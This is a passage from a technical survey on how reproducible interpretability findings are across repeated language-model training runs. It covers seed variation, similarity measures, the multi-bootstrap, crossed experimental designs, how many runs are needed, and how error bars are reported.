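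Nandan and colleagues say this work found significant alignment between the features of different language models. Compared with the Pythia-70M baseline, even a score of 0.35 between two language models would count as high agreement.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied a similar baseline to pruning, which sets some of a trained model's weights to zero. Two features matched if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine was at least 0.7. Only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched between autoencoders trained with different seeds on the same model, but this rate changed consistently as the researchers pruned more weights. For Gemma 3, removing the 60% of weights with the smallest values lowered it from 2.7% to 2.1%. So researchers can detect a change in the language model even with a very unreliable set of features, if they repeat the measurement. However, a pruned model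 keeps the original's axes, so this experiment avoids the hardest part of comparing independent runs.

Agreement between training runs varies too much across studies for one study's baseline to be reused in another. Autoencoders trained on the same model shared 30% of their features in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, compared with 1.1% to 3.9% in the pruning study. Measured agreement also depends on what is matched. Gerasimov and colleagues found that even unstable features occupy regions that reappear across seeds, so comparing those regions would show more agreement than comparing individual features.

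### Whole representations

Researchers can avoid matching anything by comparing how two models arrange the same inputs. The most common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). It takes each model's kernel K(a, b), the table of inner products defined above for the Platonic representation hypothesis, after subtracting the average activation vector. The similarity is the cosine between the two tables:

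CKA = Σ K₁(a, b)·K₂(a, b) / √(Σ K₁(a, b)² · Σ K₂(a, b)²)

Each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. Since a rotation leaves the kernel unchanged, CKA doesn't show whether two models encode a concept in the same number of units.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, used CKA to compare the residual streams of small GPT-style models trained with different seeds. They trained 26 variants, most of them 50 times each, and found that the residual stream was consistently more similar between runs than the attention heads that write to it. Part of this difference may come from the measures, because they used CKA for the residual stream but a different score for the heads, and the two scales aren't equivalent. Gröger and colleagues showed that measures like CKA also give unrelated models a positive score when there are few inputs relative to the number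 of units, and Bali and colleagues used only 100 prompts.

The largest public set of repeated runs is PolyPythias, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted full probes to a weighted mix of all layers at many checkpoints, for seven tasks including part-of-speech tagging, sentiment and text topic. They measured each probe's F1 and codelength. Runs of the same size followed similar curves. At every size, the scores began to improve around update 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and neared their final values by about update 10,000. Larger models had higher F1 scores, and models above 100 million parameters also had shorter codelengths on tasks about meaning.

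The paper calls updates 1,000 to 10,000 an initial learning phase, in which the models encode linguistic information, and updates 10,000 to 100,000 a critical phase. During the critical phase, each run's answers to test questions moved closer to its final answers.

The paper reports correlations of 0.99 for F1, 0.98 for codelength and 0.94 for the change in representations between checkpoints. These correlations compare the learning curves of different model sizes, so they don't measure agreement between seeds. Curves that rise over the same stretch of training and then level off will correlate strongly even if their final values differ.

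The other measure is the subspace angle. A probe's weights define a set of directions in activation space, and the angle between two such sets is 0° if they coincide and 90° if they are perpendicular. Van der Wal and colleagues calculated the angle between successive checkpoints of one run, and it fell to about 20° by the end of training. Used this way, the angle shows how quickly a run is still changing. It would be of little use for comparing two different runs, because if their activations differ only by a random rotation, the angle will be close to 90° even though they contain identical information.

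The PolyPythias probes don't match units across seeds either. Codelengths are shorter for probes with few large weights, so the codelength might be slightly longer in a run that spreads a concept over many units. But equal codelengths would not show that two runs use corresponding units, or even the same number of them. Changing the seed changes both the initial weights and the data order, so differences between the runs can't be traced to one or the other.

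Repeating a training run can also reveal failures that a single run would miss. Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs had sudden spikes in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. Their weight statistics diverged from those of the other runs long before their accuracy dropped. None of the forty runs of smaller models behaved this way, which could mean that larger models are less stable. But the evidence is weak, because two failures placed at random among the fifty runs would fall in the same size group about 18% of the time.

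### Predictions

Agreement in what the models predict is a separate matter, since two runs can encode the same information and use it differently. To compare answers to multiple-choice questions, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. It settled at about 0.5 between each new run and the original run of the same size. If four options are equally popular, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that the two runs choose the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Runs with similar overall accuracy can therefore answer many individual questions differently.

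Agreement was higher early in training, at about 0.7 around update 1,000, when the models had only just started to do better than chance. The researchers suspect that all the runs were choosing the same wrong answers at first. High agreement therefore does not always mean that models have learned the same concept.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probabilities that runs assign to the next token. They used five PolyPythias runs of each size and 4,662 tokens of English text. For two runs with predictions p and q, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

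D(p, q) = Σ p(s)·log [p(s)/q(s)]

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens s. It is zero if the predictions are identical. Agreement went through four phases.

| Updates | Agreement between runs | What the runs predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | All tokens about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Mostly the overall frequency of each token |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Predictions start to depend on context |
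| After 2,000 | Rises slowly, faster in larger models | Predictions make more use of distant context |

The loss fell throughout, so during the third phase the runs became better at predicting text while growing less alike. This can happen because models can improve while making different errors. Suppose two models each give 100 words a probability of 0.01. Both have a loss of 6.6 bits on the correct word, and the divergence between them is zero. After some training, both give the correct word a probability of 0.5, but each gives 0.4 to a different wrong word. If each model spreads its remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 98 words, the loss has fallen to 1 bit and the divergence has risen to 3.4 bits.

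In the smallest models, agreement between runs never recovered much and ended near its level before training. Runs of larger models agreed more by the end, and Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable predictions. The largest of these models has only 410 million parameters, so it is uncertain how far the trend continues.

The runs agreed most on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and their predictions of rare tokens differed more after training than before it. Many function words are also frequent tokens, but a regression that included both properties supported the same conclusions. If units follow the same pattern, units for common grammatical concepts should recur across seeds more reliably than units for rare topics. But differences in predictions do not establish this,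 because two runs could have the same unit for a rare topic and connect it to different words.

### Attention heads and token patterns

Attention heads control how much information each token in a transformer takes from earlier ones. A head's attention weights on a prompt form a table in which each row adds up to 1. Bali and colleagues measured the similarity of two heads by the cosine between their tables, averaged over 100 prompts. For each head, they found the most similar head in the same layer of each other run, then averaged those similarities across runs.

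Heads in the first and last layers matched best. In one eight-layer model, the average score was close to 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The dip in the middle layers was larger in deeper models. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores slightly but did not change the pattern.

The absolute scores are hard to interpret because even unrelated tables share the same first row, since the first token can attend only to itself. If two heads each put all their attention on a single token in each row, and never on the same token after the first row, their cosine in a prompt of n tokens is still 1/n, or 0.2 for five tokens and 0.02 for fifty. Bali and colleagues found that stability falls sharply with longer prompts and attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens. Some of the fall may come from the shared first row instead.

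The optimiser also affected agreement. Replacing Adam with AdamW, which applies weight decay differently, made attention heads much more similar between runs in the deeper models, but had no such effect on the residual stream. Perplexity hardly changed. A hyperparameter can therefore change how reproducible a model's parts are without much changing how well it predicts text. This result is about attention heads, and AdamW may not have the same effect on concept-aligned units.

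Attention heads with a specific function may appear at about the same point in training in every run but in different layers. Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how Pythia models use context to distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", in *Start Making Sense(s)*. In nine runs of the 14-million-parameter model, they looked for the head that attended most strongly from "lamb" to the word before it. This attention increased most between updates 1,000 and 2,000 in every run. By the end of training, the strongest head was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the others.

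This head may not be specific to ambiguous words. The clue always came immediately before the noun, and many heads attend to the previous token whatever it is. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that these previous-token heads also tend to appear around update 1,000 in all seeds, while their positions vary considerably. Both results suggest that chance affects where a function appears more than whether or when it does. They also show a weakness of matching within layers, since a researcher who compared only layer 3 might conclude that half the runs had no such head.

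In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) instead studied how a model's heads respond to different kinds of token. They trained a two-layer model with 16 heads and 3 million parameters four times, each time with different initial weights and data order. For each head and each token in context, they estimated whether small changes to the head's weights that raise the overall loss also tend to raise the loss on that token. This gave each token 16 scores, which they reduced to a position on a map. Spaces, numbers, word beginnings and other kinds of token occupied similar parts of the map in all four runs.

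This resembles agreement between whole representations, because the maps show which tokens a model treats alike but not which head does this. Wang and colleagues also judged the similarity between seeds mainly by eye. In the run they describe in detail, one direction explained about 95% of the variation in scores at the end of training, so differences between runs in the remaining 5% could be hard to see.

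### Which view the evidence supports

The probing results best fit the first view, that the prediction task and the text largely determine what a model encodes. If so, runs of the same size should learn similar information at similar times, as the PolyPythias runs did. Scores also rose with model size, and the predictions of larger models agreed more. But all the PolyPythias runs used the same amount of text, so they don't test whether more text would add concepts. They also give no reason to expect a single unit for each concept.

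The small percentage of matching units is weak evidence for the second view, because a model needs few units to represent plurals. The LSTMs with number units had only a handful of them among 1,300, so the match rate across all units could have been below 1% even if every run had a number unit. If 1.3% of the units in GPT-2 Medium are shared, that is still more than a thousand units, including some for plurals and verb forms.

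The GPT-2 results even count against a strong version of the second view. If chance decided in each run whether a concept gets its own unit, a unit in one run should often have a close match in some of the other runs and none in the rest. Gurnee and colleagues found little such variation. They measured each unit's correlation with its best match in each of the other four models, then compared the highest of the four correlations with the lowest. The difference averaged only 0.049 across all units and 0.105 across the shared units. Units therefore tended to recur in all the runs or in none. The varying positions of attention heads support a weaker version, in which chance decides where a function appears.

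Evidence at every level supports the third view, because the amount of agreement depends so much on how researchers measure it. Changing the threshold multiplied the share of common units by almost five, and two autoencoders trained on the same model often had few features in common. The scores are also on different scales, so a kappa of 0.5, a cosine of 0.70 between attention tables and a 1.3% share of matching units can't be ranked by agreement. Each needs its own baseline, such as rotated activations for units or a second autoencoder for features.

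## Designing and analysing a study over repeated runs

The number of training runs a study needs depends on whether its claim is about one trained model or about the procedure that produced it. The claim that Radford and colleagues' model has a sentiment unit is about one model, so a researcher can check it by probing that model again with other labelled reviews, without training a second one. The claim that training on reviews produces a sentiment unit is about a procedure, which includes the text, the architecture, the hyperparameters and the rule for drawing the initial weights. For that claim, the model is a single observation, however many labelled reviews the researcher tests it on. Claims about the effect of training-set size or hyperparameters are nearly always about procedures.

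Sellam and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical study of gender bias. A BERT model has a bias score of 0.35, and an intervention lowers it to 0.25. The researchers then train a new model with the intervention from the start, and measure a score of 0.30. With one run of each, they can't tell whether the new approach works less well or the new model just had less favourable initial weights.

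### The MultiBERTs and the multi-bootstrap

The 25 MultiBERTs were trained on text from books and English Wikipedia and differ only in their training seed. Each run made two million updates on batches of 256 sequences, which took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. On most tasks the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models, but it beat all of them on one task and did worse than all of them on another. These exceptions may be due to chance or to a difference in training procedure, since the original was trained for half as many updates.

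Sellam and colleagues proposed the multi-bootstrap for analysing such runs. A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary by repeatedly drawing new samples, with replacement, from the data. The multi-bootstrap resamples the training runs and the test items together. Suppose three runs answer four test items as follows, where 1 marks a correct answer.

| Run | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Accuracy |
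|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The average accuracy is 75%. In each round, the researcher draws three runs with replacement, say B, B and C, and four items, also with replacement, say 2, 3, 4 and 4. She scores each drawn run on the drawn items, which gives 25%, 25% and 100%, and records the average, 50%. After about 1,000 rounds, the spread of the recorded averages approximates the error in the original 75%. If she has fitted several probes to each model, she averages over all the probes for each drawn run in every round.

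To compare two procedures, the researcher calculates the difference between their averages in each round of resampling. She uses the share of rounds in which the supposedly better procedure does worse as the p-value. Both procedures get the same drawn items, so an unusually easy set raises both averages. If each modified model started from one of the original models, she draws the two together as a pair. If she trained the two groups of models separately, she draws runs from each group independently.

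Sellam and colleagues applied a paired analysis to a measure of gender bias, the correlation between a system's errors on 60 occupations and the gender balance of those occupations. The system was a small classifier on top of a frozen BERT, much like a probe, and they trained it five times for each BERT model. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on BERT's training seed. They then trained each BERT for another 50,000 updates on text with swapped gender pronouns. Afterwards the correlations ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, which overlaps with the earlier range. But the correlation fell for most models, and the paired analysis found an average reduction of 0.162 (p = 0.001).

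Next, they trained 25 new models on the swapped text from the beginning. The correlation was 0.064 lower than with the shorter treatment, and the unpaired analysis gave p = 0.132. The p-value fell to 0.005 when they resampled only the runs and treated the 60 occupations as fixed, and to 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations. A researcher who ignored the limited number of occupations would have reported a clear effect that the full analysis does not support.

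The bootstrap's mathematical justification assumes many runs and many items. With few runs it understates the uncertainty, because a bootstrap of n runs uses a variance that is (n − 1)/n times the usual estimate. The part of the standard error that comes from the runs is about 11% too small with five runs and 18% too small with three. Resampling three runs also gives only ten different combinations, so 1,000 rounds mostly repeat the same ones.

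### When pairing helps

Two models trained with the same seed aren't necessarily a useful pair. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports how much the loss varied over five runs of a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Five runs are too few to rank these values, but either source alone seems to produce nearly as much variation as both. Two runs that share their initial weights can therefore end up almost as far apart as unrelated runs. A different learning rate may separate them just as much, even if they also share the data order.

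Pairing may still help in some cases. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the baseline's average score varied by 0.5 points over three seeds, while the gain from an extra training stage varied by 0.2. Researchers can estimate the correlation between paired runs from their own results. For those without paired runs, Sellam and colleagues recommend treating the two groups as independent, which overstates the error unless the correlation is negative.

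### A crossed design

A study has to vary training-set size, hyperparameters and random seed in combination to separate their effects. For example, a researcher could choose three training-set sizes (10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words) and three learning rates, and train five models with different seeds for each combination. With five probe seeds for each of the 45 models, she would fit 225 probes per concept. She would also have to decide whether to hold the number of passes or the number of tokens seen constant, because the two designs measure different effects of training-set size.

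Existing collections cover only parts of this design. The MultiBERTs vary only the seed, and the PolyPythias vary the seed and model size. The MiniBERTas vary the text and some hyperparameters, but don't repeat any setting with several seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues list two other collections: ten GPT-2 runs across two model sizes, and ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model whose checkpoints are not public. Cost is the obvious obstacle. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that independent repetitions are uncommon in comparisons of models with billions of parameters, and cites two with a single training run per method.

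In the crossed design, a single probing score is the sum of several parts:

score = μ + Sᵢ + Hⱼ + (SH)ᵢⱼ + Rᵢⱼₖ + Pᵢⱼₖₗ + T

Here μ is the overall average, Sᵢ is the effect of training-set size i, and Hⱼ is the effect of hyperparameter setting j. The interaction (SH)ᵢⱼ is the combined effect of that size and setting beyond their separate effects. Rᵢⱼₖ is the effect of training seed k with that size and setting, and its variance is the between-run variance. Pᵢⱼₖₗ is the effect of probe seed l on that model, and T is the error from the particular test items, which all models share.

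The interaction can matter more than either separate effect. Suppose the best unit's average accuracy is as follows.

| Training words | Lower learning rate | Higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 80% | 84% |
| 1 billion | 90% | 86% |

The effect of the learning rate depends on the amount of training text. The higher rate scores four points better than the lower one with little text and four points worse with a lot, so the two rates have the same average, 85%. More text adds ten points at the lower rate but only two at the higher one. Researchers who each studied a different rate would therefore disagree about the value of more text, even if they had made no mistakes.

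Detecting an interaction takes more runs than detecting a simple difference of the same size. The effect of learning rate at one size is a difference between two averages. The interaction is a difference between two such effects, so its variance is twice as large. With five runs per cell and a between-run standard deviation of 2 points, the interaction's standard error is about 1.8 points. The eight-point interaction in the table would be obvious, but a two-point one would be hard to distinguish from variation between runs.

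### Estimating the sources of variation

*Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) recommends fitting all such terms at once with a linear mixed-effects model. The model has fixed effects for values the researcher wants to compare, such as the three training-set sizes, and random effects for things only sampled, such as seeds. The fit estimates a variance for each random effect. *DECoVaC* (2019) arranges the terms in a hierarchy and adds one for reruns with the same seed, which can differ slightly because graphics cards may add numbers in a different order each time.

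Hagmann and colleagues tested this approach on a method for fine-tuning a text-summarisation model. They trained the model with three strengths of regularisation, two types of noise and five seeds, 30 runs in all, and compared these with 18 runs of a baseline. They scored the summaries by how many words they shared with reference summaries. The best run of the new method scored 44.72, ahead of the best baseline run at 44.15, but over all 30 runs the new method averaged 41.06, well below the baseline. The strength of regularisation accounted for 15.0% of the variance in scores and the seed for only 0.7%. Most of the remaining variance came from differences between the texts.

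The reversal depends partly on the question being asked. The strongest regularisation did much worse than the other two, and anyone who tuned the method would have discarded it. An average over all settings applies to someone who picks a setting without tuning. The small share for the seed is also weak evidence about training language models from scratch, because all 30 runs started from the same pretrained model.

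Probe seeds are cheap, but they can't replace training runs. With n runs and m probe seeds per run, the variance of a cell's average, apart from test-set error, is

σ_R²/n + σ_P²/(n·m)

where σ_R and σ_P are the standard deviations due to the training seed and the probe seed. If these are 2 points and 1 point, five runs with one probe each give a standard error of 1.00. Fitting five probes to each model lowers it only to 0.92, whereas training 25 models with one probe each lowers it to 0.45. In Sellam and colleagues' bias study, the five scores per model had averages that spread by about 0.11 around the overall mean. If the training seed had made no difference, that spread would have been only about 0.05.

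Estimates of σ_R are imprecise. If five runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 1.2 to 5.7 points. Pooling the nine cells of the crossed design narrows the interval to between 1.6 and 2.6. But pooling assumes that runs vary equally in every cell. That may be false, since larger models agreed more across seeds than smaller ones in Fehlauer and colleagues' study.

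*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena in 96 configurations, using a learning score from 0 to 1. The gap between the highest and lowest seed had a median of 0.020, but exceeded 0.160 in a tenth of cases. The top tenth therefore began at eight times the median, whereas it would begin at less than twice the median if scores were normally distributed with the same variance everywhere. The learning score compresses differences near chance, which explains some of this unevenness. Researchers should therefore check the spread in each cell before pooling, and should use standard deviations to compare studies, because the gap between the highest and lowest run tends to grow with the number of runs.

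### Retuning or holding hyperparameters fixed

To find out whether developers who get more text will end up with more concept-aligned units, a researcher should retune the hyperparameters at each training-set size, because the best settings change with the amount of text. Among the MiniBERTas, for instance, the best model for 1 billion words was trained with larger batches and a higher limit on updates than the best model for 1 million. If both sizes used the settings tuned for one, the comparison would partly measure how badly those settings fit the other.

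To measure what the text itself contributes, a researcher should hold the hyperparameters fixed as the training set grows. If she retunes them at each size, a higher score with more text might come from a changed setting, such as larger batches. A crossed design, which runs every training-set size with every hyperparameter setting, can measure the effect of text in both cases. Comparing sizes within each setting shows the effect at fixed hyperparameters, and comparing the best setting at each size shows the effect with retuning.

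The researcher should choose the best setting by held-out prediction loss. Choosing by probing score would favour settings that scored high by chance on the measure she wants to report. For the same reason, she should choose the setting using one group of runs and measure its units in new ones. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* describes three runs for nearly every main comparison, but most of its learning-rate searches used a single seed, so a rate may have won partly because it suited that seed.

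Searching for good hyperparameters also adds random variation. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured this on five tasks, including image classification and fine-tuning BERT. Repeating the search with all other seeds fixed produced, on average, about as much variance as changing the initial weights. Ideally, a researcher would therefore repeat the search for every run, but with k runs and T trials per search, this takes about k·T trainings. Tuning once and reusing the chosen hyperparameters takes k + T. For five runs and 25 trials, that is 125 trainings compared with 30.

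Tuning once makes the runs correlated, since they all share any luck in the search. If each run's score has variance V and any two runs correlate at ρ, the variance of their average is

V/k + [(k − 1)/k]·ρV

The first part shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρV. With ρ = 0.2, even an unlimited number of runs is no more informative than five independent ones. In the most favourable of Bouthillier and colleagues' tasks, 100 runs that differed only in their initial weights estimated average performance about as precisely as two fully independent runs. Randomising everything except the search gave much more precise estimates on some tasks, and took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 when the search was randomised too. This matters for claims about a procedure that includes tuning, but not for claims about one particular setting.

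### Why the best run misleads

Researchers sometimes train several models and analyse only the best. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five runs is on average 2.3 points above the mean, and the best of 25 is 3.9 points above it. A researcher who tried 25 runs of one setting and five of another would therefore see an average difference of 1.6 points between the best runs even if the settings were equivalent. Analysing only the best run also favours settings with more variable results. If two settings have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 3 points, the best of five runs is on average 1.2 points above the mean for the first setting and 3.5 for the second.

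Selecting the best runs may have slightly biased the comparison between MiniBERTas. Warstadt and colleagues kept the best three of 25 runs for each smaller training set, but the best three of only 10 for the largest. If predictive performance were normally distributed with the same spread at each size, the best three of 25 runs would average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean of all runs at that size, and the best three of 10 about 1.1. Selection would then have favoured the smaller sets by half a standard deviation, and the true benefit of more text would be somewhat larger than it appears.

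Dropping failed runs is a milder form of the same selection. A training procedure that fails in two of ten runs differs from one that never fails, so the average should include those runs, or the study should report the failure rate alongside the average of the rest. Researchers also need a rule for what counts as a failure. Van der Wal and colleagues called a run an outlier if its accuracy lay more than two standard deviations from the mean of the ten runs at the same model size. That rule can't identify any outliers among five runs, because no value among five can lie more than two standard deviations from their mean.

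### Three outcomes to measure

The best unit's score most directly measures whether a model has a concept-aligned unit. The researcher searches for the best unit separately in each model and scores it on held-out examples.

The number of units above a threshold shows whether the model has several units for the concept. The researcher has to set the threshold before seeing the results, for example above the accuracies that the same search finds with shuffled labels or in an untrained network. Every model also has to be tested on the same number of items, because noise pushes units across the threshold and fewer items mean more noise. On 1,000 items, a unit with a true accuracy of 79% has about a 22% chance of scoring above 80%. If a model has 100 such units and few just above the threshold, its count will be about 22 too high. Resampling the items in a multi-bootstrap adds more of this noise,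 so for counts it is safer to resample only the runs and check the result on a second set of items.

The third outcome is the gap between the full probe's score and the best unit's. If the best unit improves by five points and the gap shrinks by five, the full probe's score has not changed, so the concept has probably become more concentrated. If the best unit improves and the gap stays the same, the full probe has improved by the same amount, which suggests that the model encodes the concept more clearly.

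A gap in percentage points depends on how easy the concept is, though. In the worked example with two noisy units, suppose the concept is spread evenly over four units instead. The gap between the full probe and the best unit is then 15.0 points if the full probe scores 84.1%, 13.6 points if it scores 97.7%, and only 2.3 points if it scores nearly 100%. To correct for this, the researcher can convert each accuracy a into z = Φ⁻¹(a), the number of standard deviations that corresponds to it, and calculate

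m = (z_full / z_unit)²

This gives m = 4 in all three cases. For the sentiment unit on film reviews, where the full probe scores 92.88% and the unit scores 92.30%, m is about 1.06. Using m allows a fairer comparison between models whose full probes differ, but m is not a literal count of units, since Donnelly and Roegiest showed that other units carry much of the same information.

### How many runs

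Suppose the best unit's score has a between-run standard deviation of 2 points, and the test set adds an error of 1 point that all runs share. With accuracy near 90%, a test set of about 900 items has an error of that size. The ratio of two to one is plausible. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the seed in repeated fine-tuning runs caused about twice as much variation as the sampling error that researchers usually quote. The standard error of the average over n runs is

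√(2²/n + 1²)

which is 1.34 points for five runs and 1.08 for 25. More runs can never bring it below 1 point, because they all face the same test items. Beyond a certain number of runs, labelling more examples helps more than training more models.

A comparison between two settings is less affected by the test set, because most of the shared error cancels when both settings face the same items. Ignoring it, the number of runs per setting needed to detect a true difference δ is

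n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²·σ²/δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power). With σ = 2 and δ = 2, n is about 16. The exact figure is 17, because the researcher also has to estimate σ. With only five runs per setting, she would detect the difference about 30% of the time.

If two settings differ by 2 points on average and each has a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, a random run of the better setting beats a random run of the other 76% of the time. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest treating an improvement as meaningful when this figure is about 75% or higher, so a 2-point difference would count as meaningful here. In their simulations, comparing single runs missed about three quarters of meaningful improvements.

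The number of runs also limits what a researcher can say about how reliably a unit appears. If a procedure produces a unit with probability p, the chance of finding it in all n runs is pⁿ. When the unit does appear in all n runs, the lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval for p is the value that makes this chance 2.5%, which is 0.025^(1/n).

| Runs per setting | Standard error of one setting's average | Difference detectable with 80% power | Lower bound if every run has the unit |
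|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.53 points | 4.6 points | 29% |
| 5 | 1.34 points | 3.5 points | 48% |
| 10 | 1.18 points | 2.5 points | 69% |
| 16 | 1.12 points | 2.0 points | 79% |
| 25 | 1.08 points | 1.6 points | 86% |

A unit that appears in three of three runs may therefore appear in fewer than a third of all runs. To raise the lower bound to 90%, a researcher would have to find the unit in every one of about 35 runs. The calculations above for the French and Italian models allowed a 5% chance instead of 2.5%, which gives lower bounds of 37% for three runs and 74% for ten. The detectable differences in the first rows are slightly too small, again because σ is uncertain.

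Pairing can greatly reduce the number of runs needed if paired runs are strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.75, the variance of the difference falls to a quarter of its unpaired value, and about six pairs are enough to detect the 2-point difference. A crossed design also uses each run in more than one comparison. With three learning rates and six runs per cell, every training-set size has 18 runs, enough to detect a 2-point difference between two sizes averaged over those learning rates.

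### Why 45 pairs are not 45 observations

Studies of agreement between runs often compare every run with every other. Ten runs form 45 pairs, which makes the data look more plentiful than they are, because each run belongs to nine pairs. One unusual run can therefore lower nine of the 45 scores, and two can lower 17.

To see how much this matters, write the similarity of runs i and j as

sᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + aⱼ + eᵢⱼ

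where aᵢ measures how typical run i is, and eᵢⱼ is specific to the pair. If the differences between scores come entirely from the a terms, two pairs that share a run correlate at 0.5, and two pairs with no run in common don't correlate. Each pair shares a run with 16 of the other 44, so the average correlation is 0.5 × 16/44, or about 0.18. With k = 45, the formula for correlated runs above gives a variance of V/5. The 45 pairs then contain as much information as five independent ones, and a standard error that treats them as independent is three times too small. If the differences come entirely from the e terms, the pairs are uncorrelated and the usual calculation is correct. Real cases lie somewhere in between.

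A researcher can avoid the problem by treating the run as the unit of analysis. One way is to leave out each run in turn, recalculate the average similarity of the remaining 36 pairs, and estimate the error from how much the ten results vary. Another is to bootstrap the runs and rebuild the pairs in each round. If a round draws the same run twice, she has to leave out the pair it forms with itself, because its perfect similarity would inflate the average.

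## Reporting the results

A score of "90% ± 2 over three seeds" may come from three language models trained from scratch or from one model probed three times. The ± includes variation between language-model training runs only in the first case, so readers need to know what the researchers repeated.

### What "three seeds" can mean

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, examined whether language models encode who is supposed to leave in sentences like "John promised Mary to leave", using 48 test items in English, Chinese and German. They repeated only the probe fitting, with three seeds, and tested each linear probe on each item after fitting it to the others. There was no random split, so the seed presumably changed only the probe's starting weights. The standard deviation over seeds was at most 0.064, or about three of the 48 items. This figure excludes variation from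 the choice of items, which they assessed with a separate bootstrap, and from the training of the language models.

Even the choice of probe seed can affect a conclusion. The main table gives results for one seed. In all seven models, the probes with that seed matched or outperformed a method that reads the answer from intermediate activations through the model's own output layer. The two methods tied at 60.4% in Gemma-4 E4B, but the probe averaged 56.9% over all three seeds, which would have put it behind.

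In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) probed 11 models for whether an answer to a question was correct. They used three seeds to vary which questions went into the training and test sets. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. According to their appendix, its standard deviation over seeds was below 0.02 for ten of the models. However, the main table has ± values of 0.03 or 0.04 for three models. The caption does not define these values, but they must measure something else, perhaps the spread over cross-validation folds.

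In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on extra sentences like "donated the books to the library", using five seeds. The model's preference for this form over "donated the library the books" grew by 0.73 ± 0.07 bits per word. The ± is the standard deviation over the five runs, which all started from the same pretrained model, so it doesn't measure how much the result would vary if GPT-2 were pretrained again.

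The effect also varied much more between verbs than between seeds. Guo and colleagues' t-test has nine degrees of freedom, which matches the ten verbs they manipulated. Its effect size of 1.65 implies a standard deviation across verbs of 0.73/1.65, or about 0.44 bits, which is six times the spread over seeds.

*Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026), a study of models trained on DNA, reports three fine-tunings of a single pretrained model in one table and three separate pretraining runs in another. The researchers fine-tuned each model in the second table once, so the ± there combines variation from pretraining and fine-tuning. One seed can also control two sources of variation in a probe's training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) states that its three seeds change both the data split and the probe's starting weights, so readers know that the spread covers both.

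Error bars in the same figure may not be comparable. For one figure, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained 100 probes with different seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The 95% interval for the probes shows how much the result might change with another 100 seeds, while the interval for the language models shows the error from a limited test set. An ordinary bootstrap would not work well for the probes, because a sample of 100 drawn with replacement has a 63% chance of including the original best probe, which would then be selected again. The paper therefore used a smoothed bootstrap, which slightly varies the scores of the seeds it draws.

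### What a single run would have shown

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* examines the effect of adding 500 updates of training on artificial sequences, such as interleaved pairs of brackets, before ordinary training. Earlier researchers had argued that this extra stage helps models learn grammar. The study compared models trained with and without it, at several sizes and on four mixtures of training text.

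The researchers trained most configurations only once. They used three seeds for the models with 3 billion parameters trained on one text mixture, and each seed changed both the initial weights and the data order. The table shows the effect of the bracket stage for each seed.

| Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten benchmarks (points) | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| Grammar test, BLiMP (points) | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
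| Prediction loss when a list of nouns recurs (lower is better) | −0.073 | +0.014 | −0.040 |

Each of the three seeds alone would support the same conclusion about the benchmarks, where the 95% interval for the average effect, based on variation between seeds, is 1.5 to 2.1 points. On grammar, a reader who saw only seed 1 might conclude that the bracket stage does slight harm, while seed 3 alone would seem to support the earlier theory. The average effect on BLiMP is +0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −1.3 to +1.8 calculated the same way, so these three seeds can't distinguish a modest benefit from modest harm.

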